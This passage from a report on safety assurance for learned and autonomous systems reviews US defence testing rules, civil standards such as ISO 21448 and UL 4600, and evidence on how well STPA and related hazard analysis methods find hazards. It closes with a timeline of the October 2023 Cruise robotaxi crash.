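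- The testers must hold back an independent set of test data. It shares no images with the developers' data, the developers never see it, and it includes examples unlike those used in training.
- The programme manager must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- The testers must evaluate the detector as part of the truck and together with its crew, including the consequences of possible errors.
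- The test strategy must include simulation of rare and dangerous conditions, a plan for validating the simulation, and a strategy for assessing the safety of critical AI functions.

Testing the network by itself is optional. This makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether the truck is safe, but the government might not examine what the detector misses in poor light until the truck is nearly finished.

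The manual lists combinatorial testing and a few other techniques as examples but doesn't specify how to search for hazards, so a team could base its safety strategy on an STPA, an FMEA or something much weaker. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department did not consider its test procedures for them mature. It would cover the truck's detector, which learned from labelled pictures, but not the reinforcement-learning pilots that flew the X-62A. Those pilots are still subject to general testing policy, without the extra requirements for AI.

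A separate binding instruction requires a programme to address digital engineering in its acquisition strategy, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. But the instruction does not describe how testers should get and use the digital twins and linked data.

### Two guidebooks

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development calls model-based systems engineering and digital engineering "key enablers" of continuous testing. This first release leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, generative AI and safety engineering to later ones.

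The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends STPA, but the guidebook "is not a directive". It explains the four steps and cites a case in which analysts found further problems in a neural-network-controlled aircraft after it had gone through the mandatory safety processes. It also warns of "a wide discrepancy in the quality of results", depending on the analysts' skill and on whether experts in the system take part. The guidebook adds that STPA does not directly give a risk's probability and severity, although a team can combine it with a risk assessment.

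The warning about quality matters to buyers because a poor STPA would satisfy a contract that merely requires one. Buyers would do better to specify who must take part, have outsiders review the control structure, and require a test or a design change for each loss scenario.

### What has happened to the offices since

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual and approves exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Its authorised civilian posts totalled 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO.

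GAO found that some of the remaining staff now oversee more programmes, or programmes in fields where they lack expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congress had asked the office to explain how the reorganisation affected testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office missed the deadline and had still not answered in May 2026. By August, the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Outsiders will now find it harder to tell whether anyone is applying the manual.

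The manual makes the Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for guidance on testing AI. In August 2025, the department placed the office under its research and engineering branch, so it no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It is now called the Super Intelligence Office because the president ordered agencies in September 2026 to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The new name does not change existing rules. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two of its leaders.

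The guidebooks have had less attention. Even after the department began calling itself the Department of War in 2025, *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the office that wrote the guidebooks, still described the September guidebook as in development and due in 2024. A test team relying on that page would not know the guidebook was finished.

A larger change may follow from a November 2025 memorandum in which the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. Its effect on the manual is unclear. Testers could also gain influence, because when GAO finished its 2025 audit, officials were drafting a policy that would involve them in writing requirements and contracts. That policy would make some of the guidebooks' advice binding.

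### Do programmes follow the guidance?

GAO's audits come closest to an answer, but they did not measure programmes against the manual or the guidebooks. For its 2025 audit, GAO compared policies and the documents of eight weapons programmes with practices it had observed at leading companies. It looked at policies rather than guidance because guidance is "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow".

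None of the eight programmes had considered digital twins or digital threads for testing in the acquisition strategies and test plans that GAO reviewed. Officials from nearly half of the programmes drew up the acquisition strategy without asking testers for advice. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. For a learned component, a delay like this could leave testers without the training data that the manual requires. GAO also found that the department had not put its idea of testing as a continuum into policy or practice. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

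A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined the department's "Responsible AI" guidance, which covers ethics and trustworthiness as well as safety. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results of a survey in which ten parts of the department each answered questions about one use of AI:

| Question | Answers |
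|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Yes 6, no 4 |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Yes 7, don't know 3 |
| Do any requirements for this system match the Responsible AI principles? | No 4 |

Ten cases out of at least 378 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. The six offices that had identified risks may also have differed widely in how carefully they looked. Still, it is a bad sign that four had identified none. The division responsible for this guidance had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

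### Cars and other autonomous products

The most relevant standard for a missed pedestrian, such as the person in the dark coat, is ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in full in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards like this one that arise because a function is inadequate or someone misuses it, even though nothing has broken.

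Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, improve the design, and test the known hazardous scenarios. They must then argue that the unknown hazardous ones are rare enough to accept. An annex illustrates how to use STPA for the analysis, but developers may choose another method. The standard accepts simulation as one way of testing and doesn't require a SysML model.

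ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds detail about AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage its data from collection to retirement, analyse how its errors could cause harm, write an assurance argument, and plan how to monitor the component in service. It does not require STPA. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional type that ISO normally reviews within three years and cannot keep for more than six. ISO is therefore due to decide on its future by the end of 2027.

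UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers autonomous products that operate without a human supervisor. Its third edition dates from 2023. The developer has to write a safety case, another name for an assurance case, and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard includes long lists of things a developer might forget, and the safety case must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer can choose the hazard analysis method and design tools, but has to justify trusting a simulator if the argument depends on simulation. After release, the developer tracks indicators that would reveal a false assumption, such as how often the detector loses a pedestrian.

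### Aircraft

Aircraft makers are already legally required to assess safety. For large airliners, they must show that a failure condition that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. They normally start by asking what would happen if each function failed or malfunctioned, then use fault trees and FMEA. These rules do not specify how to show such a low rate for a neural network.

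In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning that assists a person or works in a team with one. The paper extends the V-model into a W by adding steps for managing data, training the model, and verifying it before and after engineers install it on the aircraft's computer. EASA also asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that their data represent it. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal guidance and acceptable means of compliance. An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to meet a rule, and an applicant may propose another.

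The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 rather than a set of requirements. The agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Neither agency requires STPA.

Both agencies have looked to industry for a more detailed process. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been jointly writing a standard for one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Publishing it would not make it binding, since a regulator would still have to accept it as a way to comply with its rules.

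### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only general law on AI among these instruments. It imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, including learned components that control road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also covers safety components in certain regulated products, and the original list of these products includes lifts and medical devices.

Under the Act, a provider must identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Designers must enable people to oversee the system and to remain aware that they may trust it too much. The Act doesn't require STPA, a system model or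 simulation.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as traffic control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to the laws on those products, which the European Commission must update with the Act's duties in mind. The maker of a car that brakes automatically would therefore not have to follow the Act's risk management rules directly.

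### How would an assessor know that the search was thorough?

An assessor can check fairly easily that a hazard analysis exists. It is much harder to check that the analysts have not overlooked something like the dark coat. The instruments call for different evidence:

| Instrument | Force | Main evidence that the search was thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the US defence department | A safety evaluation strategy, and results on data the developers have not seen |
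| Autonomous systems guidebook | Advice | An STPA by skilled analysts and experts in the system |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | An argument that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary and provisional | An assurance argument that covers the data, training and errors of the learned component |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case that answers the standard's lists and an independent assessor |
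| EASA's approach | Guidance, with formal rules of compliance proposed in 2025 | The aircraft's safety assessment, with evidence about data and training |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | Records of a continuing search for foreseeable risks |

ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring the right evidence, because developers must estimate how often hazardous scenarios they have not yet found would occur. Suppose test cars drive for 30,000 hours without meeting a new kind of hazardous scenario. New kinds should then turn up less than once in 10,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence, by the earlier calculation for clean trials. This holds only if the test drives resemble ordinary use and somebody recognises each new hazard.

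UL 4600's lists are better at catching omissions that other developers have already made than at catching hazards specific to one design, such as the mismatch between the detector's gaps and the controller's wait. An STPA is well suited to finding that mismatch, but an assessor cannot tell from its four steps how many others the analysts missed.

An assessor could get a rough idea by having two teams analyse the same system separately. If one team finds 40 hazardous scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

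$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together, the teams have found 46 different scenarios, so about four remain. (Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.) The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones, so the true number left is probably higher. A small overlap would still clearly indicate that the search was incomplete. None of these instruments requires such a comparison.

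## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

None of these laws and standards requires STPA, so developers have to decide whether it is worth using. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods such as FTA, FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more. The extra scenarios often involved software, or situations in which nothing had failed. Some of the systems had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only the analysts using STPA found its cause. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA took much less time and far fewer resources.

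The *Handbook* claims that STPA finds everything other methods find, plus extra scenarios, and supports both claims with a footnote about presentations at MIT's own workshops. The first claim is much harder to show, because a single omission would disprove it. The comparisons below mostly cover conventional systems, where STPA has its longest record.

### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students tried STPA, FMEA and FTA. Sixteen were master's students and five were undergraduates. The students rated their experience with embedded software as medium and with safety analysis as low.

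Abdulkhaleq and Wagner assigned the students at random to three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. There were therefore three reports for each technique. For each task, the group had two hours of training, then two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

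The researchers counted the requirements and sorted them into types, such as those concerning missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback. These are the averages over the three systems:

| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the requirement types covered | 70% | 63.3% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

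The STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and nearly twice as long as the FTA lists. Both differences were statistically significant, as were the differences in time between STPA and the other two techniques. The students did not rate any technique significantly easier to use or understand than another, but they rated STPA as more applicable to the task than FMEA.

Per hour of work, the STPA groups listed about 10 percent more requirements than the FMEA groups and 45 percent more than the FTA groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA the least efficient of the three methods because they measure efficiency by time alone. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so without the limit they might have found more requirements and taken even longer.

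The top row of the table gives each technique's count of requirements as a share of the total for all three. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that someone finds. They had no independent list of real requirements, however, so the row doesn't show how many each technique missed. The three shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two groups listed the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately in the total.

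There are two possible explanations for these figures. If no two techniques produced the same requirement, STPA missed everything that the older methods found, which was more than half of the total. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted shared requirements more than once, in which case the figures show only how long the lists were. This seems much more likely, since three groups analysing the same train door would surely agree on some requirements. Under either explanation, the experiment does not support the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods do.

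The figures for types are a little more useful, because a group could not raise its score by writing many requirements of the same kind. But STPA's lead over FMEA is small by this measure, and the researchers based the types partly on a classification in Leveson's own book. The experiment was otherwise careful, since the students did not know the hypotheses and the groups worked in separate rooms. It shows that beginners can learn STPA in two hours and list more requirements with it than with the older techniques.

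### Comparisons in aviation

Professional engineers have compared the methods on larger systems. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarize 60 evaluations and uses of STPA. Thomas is a co-author of the *Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. These four comparisons are the most informative:

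| System | Who used STPA | What they compared | Did they know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine control | Rolls-Royce | Causes of unsafe behaviour, against the results of the standard process | No, because nobody had found the flaws yet |
| Drone that avoids other aircraft | MIT and the US Air Force | Ways in which several controllers can fail to coordinate | There was no independent list of flaws |
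| Cooling system | Professional analysts, in a study by Thomas | Whether each method revealed the flaws behind real incidents | No |
| Several aviation systems | Experts from aviation authorities and NASA | Their findings, against those of the standard process and real incidents | No |

In 2014, Rolls-Royce engineers applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard safety assessment and two years of flight tests. They found a catastrophic common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. They also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes.

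Later, engine controls with the same purpose on other aircraft twice shut down both engines in operation. Regulators had approved these controls without an STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the shutdowns happened exactly as the STPA had predicted, and that the corrections after the second one matched those it had recommended years earlier. This is impressive because the predictions came before the events. It does not show that the older methods could not have found the same flaws, because the Rolls-Royce engineers were taking a second look at a finished design, and a second team using FMEA might also have found something the first had missed.

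In the drone comparison, Johnson's team used STPA with the coordination steps described earlier. A separate team used functional hazard analysis, which asks what would happen if each function of the system failed. Of the known hazardous coordination scenarios, about 45 percent fell into five categories that the functional hazard analysis did not cover at all. It also missed 55 percent of the scenarios in the other four categories. Altogether, it found about a quarter of the scenarios:

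$$(1 - 0.45) \times (1 - 0.55) \approx 0.25$$

The low figure is partly a result of how Johnson scored the comparison. The categories came from Johnson's own method, and the scenarios came from the STPA. The other team could at best have matched that list, and it got no credit for hazards outside it.

Leveson's own team made an earlier comparison using an aircraft's wheel brakes, so it is no more independent. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that in that comparison STPA found hazards missing from the standard aircraft assessment, especially ones involving software, people and operations.

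The cooling system is a much better test because the findings could be checked against real incidents that none of the analysts knew about. Separate teams of professionals used STPA, FTA and FMEA to analyse a design that had led to catastrophic events in service. Only STPA revealed the critical flaws, which included unsafe automatic behaviour in certain situations and mistaken assumptions about the operators.

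This evidence still comes from only one system. If all three methods were equally good and each had an even chance of revealing the flaws, STPA would be the only one to succeed in one such test out of eight. The result would be much more convincing if several teams had used each method on several systems and someone had also counted the flaws that only FTA or FMEA revealed.

Thomas and Van Houdt took a similar approach with experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessments. They learned only afterwards about incidents in service that had exposed hidden flaws. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the experts found real flaws in design, requirements and operations that independent teams had overlooked.

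Their report details the experts' opinions but omits how many of the flaws each expert found. All the experts said STPA adds value to current practice. Most believed it would have caught the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current methods. But they already knew how those aircraft had crashed, and hindsight makes the causes of an accident look much easier to find.

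A test that uses only flaws missed by the standard process is also one-sided, because it can reveal hazards that STPA finds and the older methods miss, but never the reverse. None of the 60 summaries mentions a hazard that STPA missed and another method found. There may have been none, but many of the summaries come from presentations at STPA workshops, where people are unlikely to present a project in which STPA added nothing.

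The meaning of "all the causal scenarios" also depends on what the analysts decide to include. In the STPA of the mammography robot, for example, the analysts left out the technical faults and used SHARD for them instead.

### Why the method itself might matter

Two of the aviation projects suggest that STPA does more than give engineers a second look, which any other method could also do. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, analysed a smoke control system with STPA and the standard methods in parallel. With STPA, its engineers found additional accident scenarios arising from interactions between components, as well as hidden assumptions about what people would do.

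The helicopter maker Bell planned to copy its STPA results into its standard safety assessment. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, Bell's engineers could not enter some of the unsafe behaviours they had found into a functional hazard analysis, because its categories of causes did not cover them. An analyst who fills in a form about failed functions will probably not think of a function that works as intended but at the wrong moment.

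The braking car's mismatch between the detector's gaps and the controller's wait is an example of this. An analyst filling in an FMEA would have to compare two specifications to notice it, whereas an STPA analyst starts from the release of the brakes and has to ask what information the controller had at that moment.

The same reasoning suggests where the older methods may do better. In an FMEA, engineers examine every part, so they are less likely to miss a corroded connector that seemed too minor to include in the control structure. Engineers can also use a fault tree to calculate the probability of an accident. Bell used STPA alongside the standard methods, which seems sensible for a system with many physical parts that can break.

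### Is it cheaper?

The evidence is mixed on whether STPA takes less time than other methods. Thomas and Van Houdt cite the defence company L3Harris, which reported that its engineers identified relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. The Stuttgart students needed 23 percent more time for STPA than for FMEA, although they wrote more requirements.

These figures measure different things. L3Harris counted hazards per unit of time on real projects, while the students were beginners with a fixed task. Neither figure includes the cost of training or the money a company saves by correcting a design before building it. Rolls-Royce, for example, would have avoided some late changes if its engineers had applied STPA at the start.

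STPA also requires considerable expertise. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a successful project needs a qualified facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. They also recommend a team of specialists from several fields who are open to new approaches. Such a team would probably do well with FMEA too. When a company compares its usual FMEA with an STPA led by an outside expert, it cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method rather than the people.

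### Reliability and validity

Even if STPA produces longer lists of hazards, a buyer needs to know whether a second analyst would produce a similar list (reliability) and whether the listed items are real hazards (part of validity).

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other methods that consider whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Analysts use EAST-BL to look for risks in broken links between people, tasks and information, and Net-HARMS to look for risks in a network of tasks. The researchers measured reliability by checking whether analysts produced the same results on two occasions, and validity by comparing the analysts' results with a benchmark.

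Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with two other methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. They found no statistically significant differences among the methods and concluded that all three are still worth using but need improvement.

### How a long list can score poorly

To understand how STPA could list the most risks without scoring significantly better, it helps to look at the measure. In a related study of one of these methods, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It compares an analyst's list with a benchmark by sorting every candidate hazard into one of four groups:

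- a hit (*H*) is on both lists;
- a miss (*M*) is only on the benchmark;
- a false alarm (*FA*) is only on the analyst's list;
- a correct rejection (*CR*) is on neither.

The coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{H \times CR - FA \times M}{\sqrt{(H+FA)(H+M)(CR+FA)(CR+M)}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a list with no relation to the benchmark scores 0. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a later study at the same Australian university, classifies 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

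Suppose there are 100 candidate hazards, and the benchmark includes 20 of them. Two analysts (both invented) produce lists of different lengths:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 20 | 60 |
| Hits | 14 | 18 |
| Misses | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 6 | 42 |
| Correct rejections | 74 | 38 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Analyst B found more of the real hazards but scored only half as well because of the 42 false alarms. The formula gives misses and false alarms the same weight, but an engineer working on the braking car would give misses more. A false alarm might take an hour to investigate and dismiss, whereas a missed hazard could kill someone. Analyst B's list may well be the better one for that engineer, provided the team has time to go through all 60 items.

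The score also depends on the number of candidates. If the researchers had started with 1,000 candidates instead of 100, and neither analyst had chosen any of the extra 900, Analyst B's score would have risen to 0.51 with the same list. In hazard analysis, there is no natural limit to the number of things an analyst could have listed but did not, so a score of 0.3 or 0.5 is hard to interpret without the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms.

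### What if the benchmark is incomplete?

Experts usually write the benchmark, and they can overlook hazards too. If an analyst finds a real hazard that the experts missed, it counts as a false alarm. This is a serious problem for testing STPA, because its advocates say its main advantage is finding hazards that experienced people overlook.

If 20 of Analyst B's 42 false alarms in the example turn out to be real hazards that nobody else had noticed, the corrected benchmark has 40 hazards. Analyst B's score then rises from 0.31 to 0.58 and Analyst A's falls from 0.63 to 0.31, which reverses their ranking even though neither analyst's work has changed.

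In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon asked experts to review the false alarms from a test of Net-HARMS. The experts judged that some might be credible risks. Individual participants in the test did poorly, but pooling their results improved validity significantly.

They were not testing STPA, and "may be credible" is a fairly low standard, because an expert who looks at a single risk in isolation can usually imagine some way for it to happen. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also warns that when analysts' results are pooled, "aggregating noise produces more of it". If ten analysts each add five real hazards and twenty imaginary ones, the combined list will be more complete but much harder to use.

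The cooling system comparison is valuable because it uses real incidents, which are a better benchmark than opinions. But incidents are also incomplete, because they include only hazards that have already caused trouble. A correct prediction of a rare accident may go unconfirmed for decades.

### Do different analysts agree?

Researchers can measure agreement between analysts without deciding who is right. The most detailed evidence concerns CAST, STPA's counterpart for investigating accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, 30 people who worked in safety or human factors analysed the fatal crash of the Uber test car in Tempe. They used CAST and two other methods, AcciMap and AcciNet, and repeated the exercise four weeks later.

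For CAST, the researchers gave the participants a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. The participants had an hour to match each factor to a link and classify it as a type of control or feedback failure.

| Matthews coefficient | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
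| Two different people (median) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Participants agreed with each other more when using CAST than when using the other methods, perhaps because the control structure gave them a common picture of the system, but agreement was still only moderate. When participants classified the factors a second time, they matched their own earlier answers only 43 percent of the time.

In a real STPA, analysts have to draw the control structure and think of the causes themselves. This gives them many more chances to disagree, so agreement on a complete analysis could be lower than in this study. But only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training, and experienced analysts might agree more.

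Thomas and Van Houdt describe a result more favourable to STPA. After Rolls-Royce published its analysis, other organisations gave the same engine control system to people with standard STPA training to see how consistent their findings would be. The trained people consistently found the flaws, including the common-mode failure, while teams using the standard process missed them.

The two results are compatible because ten analysts could all find the most dangerous flaw in an engine and still disagree about most other items on their lists. The flaw everyone finds matters most if it causes the accident, but no one can know in advance whether it will.

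Low agreement is a reason to use more than one analyst. If each analyst finds a random half of the hazards, two will together find about three quarters of them, and three will find about seven eighths. The gain is smaller if the analysts have similar training and overlook the same things, so it makes sense to choose people with different backgrounds.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can cheaply add another list of hazards. In the hiking app example, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. They asked it who the app might affect, what each of those people and organisations valued, and how the app could harm those values. With its help, they identified 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. It then helped them derive the 1,159 hazards from those losses, which took the model only a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

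Most of these hazards were variations on the same themes. The model also helped merge them into the final 50, but a person had to decide how specific each one should be. Some were useful. For example, Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

Other items were not really hazards in the *Handbook*'s sense. One was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. An analyst who starts with this item may add a dashboard without asking what people would use it to detect. Hong and colleagues did add one as a result of this first step of STPA. When they applied the later steps to the new design, they noticed that nobody was responsible for checking the dashboard regularly or acting on what it showed.

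Using the model also shifts work to the people who check its results. Reading and assessing 1,159 hazards would take nearly 39 hours at two minutes each. Merging them first saves most of that time, but a rare and important hazard could be lost in a broader category. In the braking car example, "the detector loses a pedestrian for longer than the controller waits" might become "the detector is unreliable", and engineers could no longer see from the description which two durations to compare.

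Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper to show that this process is practical, and their example does not measure how well the model performs against a human team. A fair comparison would give both the same design documents and benchmark, then count the real hazards each found or missed and the false ones each reported. It would also have to control for the model's training data, which may include the investigators' report on an accident, whereas a human analyst can honestly say that they have never heard of it. The Mars Polar Lander and the Tempe crash would therefore be poor tests. Researchers would need a system with real flaws that nobody has described publicly.

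Treating several runs of one model as separate analysts could also be misleading. The earlier method of estimating how many hazards remain from the overlap between two teams' lists assumes that the teams work independently. Two runs of the same model share the same training and probably miss many of the same hazards. Their lists could overlap almost completely, which would suggest that few hazards remained, even if both runs had missed the person in the dark coat.

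## How well do these methods find hazards in learned systems?

Those comparisons mostly concerned conventional machines. For learned systems, most of the published evidence is lists of hazards that nobody has tested. A list alone is weak evidence, because any method will produce one. It is stronger evidence if it includes hazards that another method missed, and stronger still if someone reproduces the hazards in a test. The best evidence would be a prediction that analysts wrote down before a real incident confirmed it, as happened with the Rolls-Royce engine control.

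Here are 13 of the more detailed analyses of learned systems, sorted in this way:

| Best evidence for the hazards | Number | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself, sometimes with expert opinion | 10 | DeepSTPA, UniSTPA, HILLS, PHASE, the driverless emergency brake, the software that reads managers' reports, the hiking app, the document search system, the five weaknesses of driving networks, and a formation flight described below |
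| Another method had missed some of them | 2 | The mammography robot, and the neural-network-controlled aircraft in the Department of Defense's guidebook |
| Somebody reproduced them in tests | 1 | RL-STPA's delivery drone |
| Real incidents confirmed the predictions | 0 | |

Of the four adaptations of STPA, only RL-STPA has been used to do more than list possible hazards. Its developers predicted that a drone might steer too weakly around a tree, and it did so in simulated wind. However, the same team made the prediction and ran the test, and most engineers would have expected strong wind to be a hazard for a small drone.

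The two analyses in the second row are also weak evidence, because the mammography team had split the work between its two methods and the aircraft analysts were re-examining a finished design. Gautham and colleagues reproduced a hazard in simulation, but it came from a malfunctioning conventional controller, so it is not evidence about learned components.

The wider literature is probably no stronger, since few of the papers that Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed produced test cases.

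### A formation flight and three case studies

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft towards a crewed lead aircraft and joins it in formation. The test has three safeguards: a filter that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace, a monitor for quantities such as speed and roll, and a safety pilot.

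The filter is a form of runtime assurance, but it does not hand control to a backup. It replaces the network's command with the nearest safe one. For each safety rule, engineers define a margin *h*, which is positive or zero as long as the aircraft can still avoid breaking the rule. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where *α* is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. Suppose *α*(*h*) is 0.2*h* per second (an invented value). A margin of 100 metres may then shrink by up to 20 metres per second, a margin of 10 metres by only 2, and a margin of zero not at all.

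Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to find several gaps around this filter before anyone had built it. If the aircraft starts too close to the lead aircraft or to the edge of the airspace, the filter may have no safe command to choose. They therefore decided that the starting position should be checked before new limits reach the filter. The safety pilot also has to know that the filter does not enforce some desirable rules, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash. Because of the analysis, they added six signals to the control structure, including ones that record what the network and the filter are doing.

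These findings about the parts around the network are useful, but they don't predict when the network itself will choose a dangerous command. One requirement is that the filter must correct any command that would bring the two aircraft too close, whatever made the network choose it. Hobbs and colleagues left it to the designers to set acceptable rates of missed and needless corrections later. The flight was hypothetical, so nobody could compare the list with the results of a real one.

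Rismani and colleagues worked with real projects and checked their findings against the literature and with experts. They had more information about some projects than others. For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. For the sepsis warning system, the main sources were a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper. Four people also tried a draft of the resulting guideline, but the researchers used their comments to clarify its wording, not to measure how many hazards they could find with it.

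An expert can confirm that a hazard is plausible without knowing whether it is present. One hazard on the sepsis list was that the system might produce a model that falls short of its performance requirements, which could happen to any model and so is hardly a prediction. A more specific entry was that the data team might include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them could score well by recognising that suspicion but give no early warning. The developers could test this by removing those variables, retraining the model and comparing the scores. Either result would be better evidence about how well the method works than ten more plausible entries.

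Companies that build automated cars have published little that outsiders could check like this. GM, which owned most of the robotaxi company Cruise, described using HAZOP, fault trees and failure mode analysis on its self-driving car. Its engineers asked how the car would stay safe if a part broke and if nothing broke. These are the right questions, but outsiders can't tell from a description of the process which hazards the engineers found.

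### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped on top of her, then drove on and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Neither is fully independent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report is silent about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has many redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a single timeline, of which these are the main events:

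| Seconds from impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer away | 19.1 mph |
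| 0 | The taxi hits her and registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
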